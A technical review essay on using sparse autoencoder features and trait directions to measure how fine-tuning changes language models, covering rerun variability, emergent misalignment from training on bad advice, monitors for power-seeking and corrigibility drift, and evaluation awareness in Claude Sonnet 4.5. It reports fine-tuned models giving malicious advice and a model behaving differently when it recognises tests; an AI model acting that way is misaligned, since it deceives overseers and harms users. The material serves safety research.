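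In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained SFT and RL models from the same base model on identical data and compared them in a shared feature space. SFT quickly added many specialised features, which stabilised early in training. RL made smaller changes that kept evolving and left most of the base model's representations intact. Disabling the features they identified made the RL model generalise worse, and amplifying them improved the base model. This is good evidence that the features affect generalisation, but it doesn't show that a second RL run would differ from the base model in the same way.

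Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six preference-training methods on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They used linear probes to test how well activations separate preferred answers from rejected ones. Separation improved with GRPO and with KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. It fell on Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 with DPO and with ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT. Using crosscoders, the researchers concluded that DPO rotates features the base model already had, while ORPO weakens them.

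As further evidence that ORPO weakens features, Sinha and colleagues followed one latent per model in a frozen SAE. There are several reasons to be cautious about this evidence. ORPO badly damaged both models in which the latent weakened. Llama's score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12, so the weaker latent may reflect that damage. The paper also gives the SAE's width as 4,096, although it follows latents numbered 6910, 10154 and 15132. It reports that one latent's median activation fell by 400%, which is impossible for a value that can't go below zero. On SmolLM3, the latent weakened after GRPO at layer 17 but not at layer 19, where the researchers had trained the SAE. An SAE applied to a layer it wasn't trained on may give a low reading for reasons unrelated to the model's training.

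Neither study compared the differences it found between training methods with the variation between repeated runs of the same method. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) set out to measure that variation in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*.

### A graph of latents that fire together

Chen and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to write structured calls to software. Every run started from the same base model. The SFT runs used 900 examples and the DPO runs used 398 preference pairs, and both trained LoRA adapters of the same size. The GRPO runs were short by industry standards, at 100 to 300 steps, but updated all the weights.

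To compare models, they used two public SAEs trained on the base model, one at layer 14 and one at layer 22. Both are TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, of which 50 are active on a token. The researchers ran each model on 500 passages of general text and recorded the latents at the last token. For latent i at layer 14 and latent j at layer 22, they computed

wᵢⱼ = average over passages of zᵢ × zⱼ

counting only the 2,000 largest products on each passage. If latent i has value 3 and latent j has value 4 on half the passages, and both are zero on the rest, the weight is 6. Each pair of latents is an edge, and the 10,000 edges with the largest weights make up the model's co-activation graph. An edge records that two latents tend to be active together, which doesn't mean that one causes the other.

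The distance between two graphs is the edge Jaccard distance:

D = 1 − (edges in both graphs) / (edges in either graph)

If x of the 10,000 edges differ, the distance is D = 2x/(10,000 + x), so a distance of 0.06 means that about 309 edges have been replaced. A change counts as detected only if the distance between the base model and the run is larger than the distance between any two reruns of the same recipe.

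| Recipe | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

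(The SFT band comes from four runs. The fifth run outside it is an earlier checkpoint with a different seeding procedure.)

SFT clearly changed the graph, but two SFT runs were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, more than half their distance of 0.057 to 0.061 from the base. A researcher with only one SFT model would have attributed some changes specific to that run to the training recipe. DPO's change is at the edge of the variation between its repeated runs, and GRPO's change can't be distinguished from the variation between its repeated runs.

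The SFT result also held in a test that Chen and colleagues preregistered on Llama 3.1 8B, using a different family of SAEs. Four SFT runs were 0.022 to 0.026 from one another and 0.044 to 0.045 from the base model.

### Why a result inside the band is ambiguous

We can estimate how much of the change the runs share. Suppose every run replaces the same s edges, and each also replaces u edges that no other run replaces. A run then differs from the base by s + u edges and from another run by 2u. On average, the SFT runs differed from the base by about 306 edges and from one another by about 181. This gives u ≈ 91 and s ≈ 215, so about 70% of the change was shared.

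For DPO at 29 steps, the averages are 167 and 164 edges, and the same calculation gives s ≈ 85. So about half of DPO's change could be common to every run, even though most of the runs fall inside the band.

DPO's shared change could also be close to zero. Many edges have weights near the cutoff for the top 10,000, so a tiny numerical difference can push them in or out. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the graph of the unchanged base model on a different type of GPU, about 187 edges changed. If the graphs, including the base model's, differ only by random changes in these borderline edges, all the distances between them will be about equal, as they are for DPO. The band can't distinguish this from a real change that makes up half the distance, so the researchers correctly treat results inside the band as non-detections. SFT doesn't have this ambiguity, since its runs are much closer to one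 another than to the base.

GRPO changed the model's behaviour. Accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling problems rose from 53% to about 89%, while SFT reached only 64%, a gain too small to distinguish from zero with so few problems. But the graphs came from general text, where a change specific to function calling might not appear. When the researchers repeated the measurement on function-calling prompts, the distances between reruns varied about 25 times as much, and even SFT fell inside the band used for comparison. Since this measurement couldn't detect the effect of SFT, it can't establish that GRPO changed little.

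The GRPO band also combines runs with different numbers of steps and includes one run with a modified reward. These differences make the band wider than variation between seeds alone would, so a real GRPO change is easier to miss. The result is consistent with Shi, Han and colleagues' finding that RL makes restrained changes, but it doesn't measure how small those changes are.

### What k reruns can certify

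Chen and colleagues report that SFT's distance from the base is 17.8 standard deviations above the mean distance between its reruns. This does not justify the extremely small probability that a normal distribution would give, because the mean and standard deviation come from six distances between four runs, and distances that share a run are not independent.

A simple argument bounds the probability. Suppose that training changes the graph no more than a rerun does, so that the base behaves like one more run. We then have k + 1 graphs, and relabelling them doesn't change any probabilities. We call a graph the odd one out if its distance from each of the others is greater than the distance between any two of the others.

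No two graphs can both be the odd one out. Suppose a and c both were, and let g be any third graph. Because a is the odd one out, the distance from a to g must exceed the distance from c to g. Because c is the odd one out, the reverse must hold, which is a contradiction. Each of the k + 1 graphs has the same chance of being the odd one out, and at most one of them can be, so the chance that it is the base satisfies

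p ≤ 1/(k + 1)

With four runs, the bound is 1/5. It depends only on the number of runs, so it would be the same if SFT had moved the graph farther. The six pairwise distances do not count as six observations. If only one run's distance from the base exceeds the band, the bound weakens to 1/k.

Reaching the usual 5% threshold takes at least 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs, and the 190 distances between pairs of runs ranged from 0.030 to 0.039. Every run was farther than that from the base model, at 0.057 to 0.064, so p ≤ 1/21, or about 4.8%.

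This bound assumes that the base is interchangeable with the runs, which isn't strictly true because the base is their common starting point. The researchers don't claim that the bound is conservative for real checkpoints. I would put more weight on the size of the SFT effect and its replication in Llama than on the difference between 1/5 and 1/21.

Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. At 29 steps, all four SFT runs were further from the base than any of the four DPO runs. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, and only two of them separate the ranges completely, one in each direction. If the recipe made no difference, the probability of complete separation would be at most 1/35. The researchers calculated this probability after seeing the result.

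However, the comparison is between whole training recipes, and SFT's learning rate was ten times DPO's. Rofin and colleagues found that higher learning rates change a model's representations more, so the gap may not come from the difference between imitation and preference learning. The two recipes also used different data and different dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter during training.

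A band measured from reruns of one training recipe can't be used to judge another recipe. When Chen and colleagues ran SFT on all the weights instead of an adapter, reruns were 0.095 to 0.126 apart and the distance from the base rose to between 0.308 and 0.319. That distance was again outside the recipe's own band, but the distances between these reruns were larger than the effect of the adapter version.

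Public models rarely come with repeated runs. Tulu 3, a set of models built on Llama 3.1 8B, has public checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning (RL). The largest step in the graph was from the base model to SFT, followed by SFT to DPO. But the only models available for estimating run-to-run variation are one pair of RL models, which were also trained with different algorithms. Even if they shared a recipe, two runs could not give a p-value below 1/3.

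### Readings that did not survive a control

Chen and colleagues also describe several conclusions that the data seemed to support until they added a control. Some came from earlier drafts of their paper.

The GRPO model's graph is concentrated on a few hubs, but the base model's graph was almost equally concentrated before RL. In the GRPO model, the most connected 1% of the layer-22 latents that received any weight, about 22 latents, received 42.9% of the total. In the base model, the share was already 42.7%, and the hubs were nearly the same. Both shares are far above the roughly 33% obtained by randomly reassigning the weights in the base model's graph, so a researcher with only the GRPO checkpoint might attribute the concentration to RL. The random reassignment tests whether the graph is unusually concentrated, but testing whether training caused this requires a comparison with the matching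 base model.

Researchers sometimes take a fall in the number of active latents as a sign that RL makes a model use fewer features. This measure failed with the TopK SAEs here because they always keep 50 latents, so the count was exactly 50 in all 20 measurements. A JumpReLU SAE lets the number vary. On Gemma 2 2B, it rose from 185 in the base model to 199 in the instruction-tuned one, the opposite of the predicted fall.

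An apparent scaling law came from dividing by dictionary width. An early draft reported that the top 1% of latents received 51.1% of the weight in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 84.0% in an 8-billion-parameter one, as if larger models were more concentrated. The first figure actually came from a 70-million-parameter pilot model. It was also the share of the top 1% of active latents, while the second was the share of the top 1% of the whole dictionary. The corrected figures are:

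| Measure | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 32,768 | 65,536 |
| Weight received by the top 1% of the dictionary | 71.1% | 84.0% |
| Weight received by the top 1% of active latents | 42.7% | 35.2% |

In the smaller dictionary, 1% is 328 latents, or 15% of the 2,226 active ones. In the larger dictionary, 1% is 655 latents, which capture more of the weight simply because there are more of them. Among active latents only, concentration falls as model size increases. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that doesn't use dictionary width, barely changes (0.728 and 0.719).

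The most surprising failure was an apparent dose effect in DPO, which disappeared once every graph was built on the same type of GPU. Originally, the number of runs outside the band rose with training, from 0 of 4 at 12 steps to 2 at 29 and 4 at 60. But the researchers had built the base graph on one type of GPU, the 12-step graphs on another and the longer runs' graphs on a third. Each graph was exactly reproducible on its own GPU type but not on the others, presumably because the GPU types round intermediate results differently. When the researchers rebuilt every graph on one type, the counts became 3, 1 and 3. The average distance from the base had hardly changed with dose, at 0.033, 0.033 and 0.034.

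With the same model, dictionary and data, changing only the hardware could move the graph about as far as changing the training seed. Counting the runs outside a band made the problem worse, because a tiny shift at the band's edge can turn a 0 into a 1. The distances would have been a better measure.

Rounding caused another error. The researchers also compared graphs by the cosine similarity of their edge weights, which they stored to four decimal places. Across 15 pairs of GRPO runs, the stored similarities took only three distinct values, so their standard deviation was close to zero. Dividing by it put SFT at 30.7 standard deviations. The researchers withdrew that number and now score a measure only if its spread between runs is larger than the rounding step.

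### Detecting a change without a learned dictionary

Chen and colleagues checked whether the SFT result depended on the trained SAEs by replacing the SAEs' encoders with 32,768 random unit vectors. They kept about 50 of the largest dot products on each token, to match the SAEs' sparsity, and rebuilt the graphs.

| Directions | Mean distance between GRPO runs | Distance from base to SFT | Standard deviations beyond the mean |
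|---|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE | 0.037 | 0.063 | 15.9 |
| Random | 0.120 | 0.160 | 16.4 |

The random directions gave larger distances throughout, but SFT stood out just as clearly. This makes sense because dot products with thousands of random directions preserve much of the geometry of the activations. If SFT moves the activations far enough, some of the largest dot products will change whichever directions we use.

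This control used a single random draw and the GRPO band instead of SFT's own, and its trained-SAE row includes graphs from different GPU types. Later tests give stronger support, because two of them don't use a dictionary at all. In this table, each recipe is scored against its own reruns:

| Measure | SFT outside its band | DPO, 29 steps | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Jaccard distance | 20 of 20 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
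| Cosine similarity of edge weights | 20 of 20 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Change in average latent values | 20 of 20 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Distance between activations | 20 of 20 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Linear CKA | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Linear CKA is a similarity score that doesn't change when the activation space is rotated, so it doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The change from SFT is clearly a property of the model. For DPO, the result depends on the measure, which is another reason not to draw a conclusion.

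*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also found that random baselines came close to trained SAEs. Part of the SAE is still trained in those baselines, whereas the random encoder of Chen and colleagues is not trained at all. One baseline freezes the decoder directions, and another freezes the encoder. A "soft-frozen" version lets each decoder direction move as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stays at or above 0.8.

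| SAE on Gemma 2 2B | Variance explained (JumpReLU) | Causal editing score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Only the soft-frozen SAE comes close to the trained SAE on both measures, and it can learn a good deal despite its random start. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The nearest of 73,728 purely random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with the chosen direction. A fully frozen decoder did match the trained SAE on one test, in which both used a single latent to identify concepts such as a text's language or topic with about 70% accuracy. With so many latents to choose from, some will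 correlate with a given concept by luck.

A synthetic test gives more direct evidence that good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has recovered the underlying features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* built activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE may therefore be good enough to detect that a model changed while lacking directions for most of the features that could have changed.

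### Naming the change is harder

Because the random directions have no labels, Chen and colleagues had to return to the trained SAE to describe what SFT had changed. They found 138 edges that the base model and all six original GRPO runs had but the SFT model lacked. Of these, 86 led to one layer-22 latent, which responds to numbers, spaces and markup. The latents at the other end of the weakened edges mostly respond to boilerplate and common function words. The researchers suggest that SFT taught the model to give less weight to boilerplate.

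The same layer-22 latent receives about a fifth of all edges in the base graph, so we would expect it to lose some edges by chance, though not 62% of the total. The description also depends on one dictionary. Neither the random directions nor the dictionary-free measures can confirm it, and the researchers did not repeat the analysis with an SAE trained from another seed.

In an unrelated study of GPT-2, a feature with a robust effect had an unreliable name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, had the model supply the recipient's name in 300 sentences where one person hands something to another. They then looked for SAE latents that fired more on failures. The best, number 17491, was labeled "cryptographic keys" and had an effect size of 2.93 standard deviations. It fired almost only when the object was "the keys", and GPT-2 failed on 93% of those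 sentences, compared with 7.5% of the rest.

Removing latent 17491 lowered GPT-2's accuracy on the "keys" sentences from 6.7% to 4.4%, which does not support the explanation that the model failed because it confused door keys with cryptographic ones. A classifier using the raw activations predicted failure as well as one using the 100 best latents. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the analysis with five sets of sentences, the model failed on at least 75% of "keys" sentences every time, but latent 17491 ranked first only once.

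Chen and colleagues cite this as a warning about seeds, but the seeds here changed only the sentences, not the model or the SAE. The instability is also milder than "one in five" suggests. The latents that ranked first in the other four runs were all among the top five in the original run, with effect sizes between 2.78 and 2.90. The group of latents was fairly stable, and small differences in the sample decided which one ranked first.

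### A changed graph is not a changed mechanism

Chen and colleagues ran two kinds of intervention to test whether the displaced edges reflected a change in how the model computes. They first removed the boilerplate latents at layer 14 and measured the layer-22 latent for numbers and markup. If SFT had weakened a real connection, the removal should have had less effect in the SFT model. Instead, the layer-22 latent rose by 4.9% in the base model and 5.7% in the SFT model. The boilerplate latents were suppressing it, despite the positive edge weights between them, and the suppression was no weaker after SFT.

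The second test, which they registered in advance, covered all the displaced edges and used 4,816 new passages. Some layer-14 latents belonged only to edges that SFT had added, and others only to edges it had lost. The researchers replaced each group's values with values from another passage and measured the KL divergence between the model's original and altered next-token probabilities. They did this in both models and computed

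interaction = (effect of added − effect of lost, in the SFT model) − (effect of added − effect of lost, in the base model)

Latents that matter equally in both models cancel out. If SFT had made the model rely more on the newly connected latents, the interaction would be positive.

| Edges kept in each graph | Added latents in SFT model, relative to random latents | Lost latents in base model, relative to random latents | Interaction |
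|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 times | 0.3 times | Not scored |
| 5,000 | 22 times | 2.0 times | −0.027 |
| 10,000 | 12 times | 7.9 times | −0.016 |

The added latents clearly affected the output, but they did so just as much before SFT. The interaction was slightly negative in both cases where the researchers could score it, at about 5% of the latents' effect in the SFT model. In the 10,000-edge graph, the added latents' average effect was 12 times that of random latents that fired about as often. The ratio of medians was only 3.5, so a minority of passages account for much of the average. In the smallest graph, the lost latents affected the base model less than random ones did, so the test failed a requirement that the researchers had set in advance.

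They had planned to claim a mechanism specific to SFT only if the results agreed across all three graph sizes. They did not agree, so the paper no longer calls the change "rewiring" and claims only that SFT reproducibly displaces the graph. The test altered the latents at one end of each edge, so it could not determine whether any individual edge carries part of the model's computation.

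## Emergent misalignment measured with SAE features and with trait directions

Interventions revealed no new mechanism in the function-calling models, but they have worked much better for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave far outside that set. It is still unclear how much of the description of emergent misalignment depends on the dictionary.

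Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that wrong advice does the same. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Wrong answers about health, law and mathematics also produced broad misbehaviour, and correct answers on the same subjects did not. (Six of Delta-Crosscoder's ten test models came from training of this kind.)

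### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues used a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base version. They applied it unchanged to the chat model before and after fine-tuning. For each latent, they calculated how much fine-tuning changed its average activation on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misbehaviour, then averaged this change over nine misaligned models. They numbered the latents from largest increase to smallest, so latent 10 had the tenth-largest increase.

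They then tested the top 1,000 latents by steering the original GPT-4o, adding each latent's decoder direction to the model's activations, and had a language model grade the answers. For the 40 latents with the strongest effect, they found the highest steering strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and they kept the ten that caused the most misalignment. As a check, they ranked the latents by their increase on the fine-tuning data instead of on the 44 prompts.

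| Latent | Rank on the 44 prompts | Rank on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | Below 1,000 |

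Ranking latents by how much they grew was a useful filter that cut 2.1 million candidates to 1,000. But the toxic persona latent ranked only tenth, and none of the nine above it was among the final ten latents that mattered most. The ranks also depend on the prompts, even when the model and dictionary stay the same.

The toxic persona latent had the strongest effect. In ordinary text it fires on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it fires on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. Adding its direction to GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Adding the direction also lowered the original model's loss on every wrong-advice dataset and raised the loss on almost all the correct ones, so training on wrong advice directly favours strengthening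 this direction.

The latent's increase separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main experiments. The latent rose even when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. But it does not track bad answers in general. It barely rose in some models fine-tuned on human-written data that gave answers the grader labeled misaligned, mostly when the models had also become incoherent.

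### What rests on one dictionary

The steering results don't depend on the SAE being accurate, because researchers can measure how adding a vector changes GPT-4o's answers however they found the vector. Wang and colleagues selected latents for causing misbehaviour, so finding that the same latents can also suppress it is a partly separate check. They also describe work without an SAE, in which Soligo and colleagues subtracted a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector made an aligned model misbehave, and removing it made several different misaligned models behave better.

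However, the number of persona features, their names and their ranks come from a single SAE. Four of the ten latents concern sarcasm, and their decoder directions are more similar to one another than the directions of random latents are. A narrower dictionary might have a single sarcasm latent, as the small dictionary in the cooking example had a single cooking latent.

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, used the same SAE to study the latents whose activation fell most. Adding some of them back restored good behaviour. Seven of the ten most effective relate to answers, explanations or advice, and these could again be one concept that a very wide dictionary has split. The most effective latent had also fallen furthest. It fires most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, and adding it brought both misalignment and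 incoherence below 1%. Subtracting the most effective of these latents from the original GPT-4o often did little to misalign it, so OpenAI describes them as protective features and the persona latents as active drivers.

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice and computed the resulting change in average activations. They ranked SAE latents by the cosine between their decoder directions and this change. For one layer of Llama, they repeated the ranking with four SAEs that differed only in their training text. They found substantially more latents relevant to misalignment with SAEs trained on chat data than with one trained only on general text.

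This is basis dependence because the model and its fine-tune stayed the same, although Arditi and Chen call the comparison preliminary. Wang and colleagues also trained their SAE only on general text and still found persona latents. But their SAE had 16 times as many latents and about 270 times as much training data, so the choice of text may matter less at that scale.

Rerunning the fine-tune had less effect. Arditi and Chen fine-tuned each model with three seeds and listed the top 200 latents each time. All three lists shared 145 latents for Llama and 158 for Qwen. This overlap shows that the fine-tune is repeatable, but because every run used the same SAE, it doesn't show that another dictionary would give the same list.

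The named latents also account for only a small part of the change. Arditi and Chen highlight ten for Llama, and the highest cosine between any of them and the difference is 0.134. That is well above chance, since the best of 131,072 random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would reach about 0.07, but it accounts for only 1.8% of the difference's squared length. If the ten directions were perpendicular, they would account for about 11% together. Setting all ten latents to zero reduced misalignment considerably but did not eliminate it.

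Most of the ten latents also grew, though less, when Llama was trained on good medical advice. Comparing only with the original model would therefore overstate how much of their growth came from the bad advice.

### Four models with different dictionaries

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, dealt with this problem by comparing each misaligned model with one trained on good answers in the same domain. They trained four models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security and used public SAEs for each. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, 30 times each.

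| Model | SAE latents | Misaligned answers after fine-tuning | Misaligned answers with the best single latent added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 25.4–35.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 | 16.7–27.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 22.9–27.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 131,000 | 20.7–26.7% | 16.3% |

The models trained on good answers gave at most one misaligned answer in 240. In both Gemma models, a single latent caused more misalignment than fine-tuning did, and at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

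Vetter and colleagues report that 7 to 27% of latents had a nonzero shift, depending on the model and layer. We can learn little about misalignment from this range, which also covers the harmless fine-tunes. Almost any fine-tune changes the activations slightly, so the percentage mostly reflects how many latents fire on the test prompts. The distribution of the shift is more informative, with a small fraction of latents accounting for most of the total.

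Most of the 200 latents with the largest increases were unrelated to alignment. But in all four models, they included latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and the 200 with the largest decreases included latents for refusals, crisis response, empathy and the assistant's identity. Similar categories appeared across the models even though each had its own dictionary.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because language models wrote the labels and the researchers sorted them by hand, with categories from earlier studies in mind. Suppose 2% of the latents in any dictionary would get a label related to sarcasm. A random list of 200 latents would then include about four of them, and there is a 93% chance that four such lists would all include at least one. Finding refusals among the latents that fell and jailbreaks among those that rose is better evidence than finding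 either category alone, but it would be more convincing if the researchers had sorted the labels without knowing which list each came from.

Latents in the same category can also have different effects. The three strongest latents in Gemma 2 each produced a different kind of misbehaviour on the same prompt, including demands for worship and rigid rules about gender.

Directions are harder to match by accident, since a cosine of 0.7 between random directions is extremely unlikely. Directions from different models have no common axes, so comparing them requires a fitted map like the one Jiralerspong and Bricken used. Within one model, it would be enough to train a second SAE, repeat the ranking and steering, and check whether the effective directions match. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Vetter and colleagues did this. Three of the four effective Llama latents that Vetter and colleagues found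 had already appeared in Arditi and Chen's results, but both teams used the same SAEs, which Arditi and Chen had released.

The labels still helped identify latents that cause misalignment. Vetter and colleagues used them to choose about 30 latents per model, and 20% of these caused misalignment. For three of the models, they compared the chosen latents with 50 random ones from the same lists of latents with large shifts. At their best steering strength, the random latents caused misalignment in an average of 0.06 to 0.20% of answers, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the chosen ones. The size of a latent's shift did not correlate with its steering effect.

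### Tracing the latents to documents

To find the kinds of text that might have produced these latents, Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated each of 23 effective latents. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and sarcastic opinion pieces. The models' training data is not public, so these documents show what the latents respond to but not where the models learned them.

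Fine-tuning on the documents did not produce coherent misalignment, even after a language model had cleaned them up and supplied matching questions. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. But Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time after fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the documents as inspiration, compared with 4.0% when the questions and answers were based on random documents.

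The new training data also worked across models. Gemma 2 reached 10.8% with data based on documents selected with a Gemma 3 latent, and at most 7.1% with data based on documents selected with its own latents. Dictionaries can therefore be compared by the effects of the text selected with their latents, without comparing labels. However, a language model also scored the documents for misalignment, so the latent was not the only filter.

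### Seven trait directions instead of a dictionary

Researchers who already know which traits they care about can measure them directly. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes an automated method that takes the name and a short description of a trait, such as "evil", and finds a direction in the model's activations that controls it. Developers can use this direction to monitor the model's personality during training, prevent unwanted shifts and identify the data that causes them.

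In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of human correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. The trait's direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations, scaled to length 1.

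During fine-tuning, they ran each checkpoint on 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations, and measured how far the average had moved along each of the seven directions since the start. A predictor used these seven numbers to estimate the share of misaligned answers. For each of four models, they fitted a separate predictor on four datasets and tested it on three other datasets. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, which is about five of the 72 test questions.

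They compared the traits with other measurements on the same 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint gets a higher predicted rate than a randomly chosen safe one. Ridge is a linear predictor, and the other two combine many decision trees.

| Measurement | Predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
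|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven trait directions | Ridge | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| "Evil" persona vector | Ridge | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Weight update, by layer | Ridge | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Seven PCA directions | Ridge | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Length of the activation change | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| SAE with 256 latents | Ridge | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
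| SAE with 256 latents | Gradient boosting | 41.9% | 2.0% | 0.975 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The seven traits clearly worked best. With the same random forest, seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%, so the choice of traits matters. However, the alarm gave little early warning. It went off before the model crossed the 6% line in four of 24 dangerous runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four.

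The comparison is less informative about SAEs. The SAE had 256 latents for activations with 3,584 or 4,096 entries, too few to reconstruct them well. Vetter and colleagues used 131,000 latents for three of the same models. The SAE was also trained on a small sample in a few seconds, and each predictor was trained on only 156 checkpoints, fewer than the SAE's 256 latents.

Nghiem and colleagues also averaged the activations before encoding them, which can hide a latent that fires rarely. Suppose a latent's value before the ReLU is 10 on one prompt and −1 on each of the other 114. The average is −0.9, which the ReLU sets to zero, even though the latent fired strongly on one prompt.

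Even so, the SAE with gradient boosting had a higher AUROC than any other alternative to the trait directions. It ranked checkpoints well but predicted rates that were too low, so many dangerous checkpoints fell below the alarm threshold. The paper's main table lists the SAE only with ridge regression, because that version missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints, so the table understates how well the SAE could rank them.

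### A probe is also a ruler

Trait directions don't depend on an SAE's random seed, but like any probe, they miss changes that researchers did not think to look for. Researchers found the persona latents in a list of every latent that changed, and they could not have identified sarcasm by monitoring only seven traits.

A probe also measures any other trait its examples share. Suppose the prompts that describe a harmless assistant are also more formal, so the fitted direction is 0.8 times true harmlessness plus 0.6 times formality. A fine-tune that lowers formality by 1 and changes nothing else would lower the "harmlessness" score by 0.6.

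Nghiem and colleagues tested how much the wording matters by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase all 70 system prompts. The resulting directions had an average cosine of 0.88 with the old ones and a minimum of 0.65. They ranked checkpoints almost as well, with AUROC falling only from 0.989 to 0.984. The scale of the scores was less stable, and the share of dangerous checkpoints missed at the same threshold rose from 1.8% to 8.8%.

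A monitor based on trait directions can correctly detect that a model is becoming misaligned without identifying which trait is responsible. Monitoring only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility led to the same decisions as monitoring all seven traits. When Nghiem and colleagues ranked the traits by importance in each model, the rankings were almost uncorrelated between models.

The predictor needs its own labelled examples too. When the researchers left bad medical advice out of the four calibration datasets and tested on it, the predictor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. A monitor calibrated on clean models never flagged models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, probably because it measures movement from the starting point.

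The best evidence that the monitor detects more than ordinary drift is a matched control, in which Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Training on the harmless answers moved Llama 72% as far along the trait directions as training on the dangerous ones. But models trained on harmless answers gave misaligned answers at most 0.5% of the time, compared with 7.4 to 26.4% for models trained on dangerous answers. The monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones.

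### Feature changes in Anthropic's system cards

Developers also compare features over the much longer training of commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports changes in the model's internal representations during training. It also describes experiments that inhibit representations related to evaluation awareness (the model's recognition that it is being tested). According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, these features responded to emails designed to provoke blackmail. Anthropic concluded that the model's recognition of tests had become more salient during training.

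In the most important control, suppressing the features made Sonnet 4.5 mention being tested much less often and, in some cases, misbehave more, though it remained at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. This supports the claim that the features influence behaviour, but steering cannot show whether they would be among the features that grew most in another dictionary.

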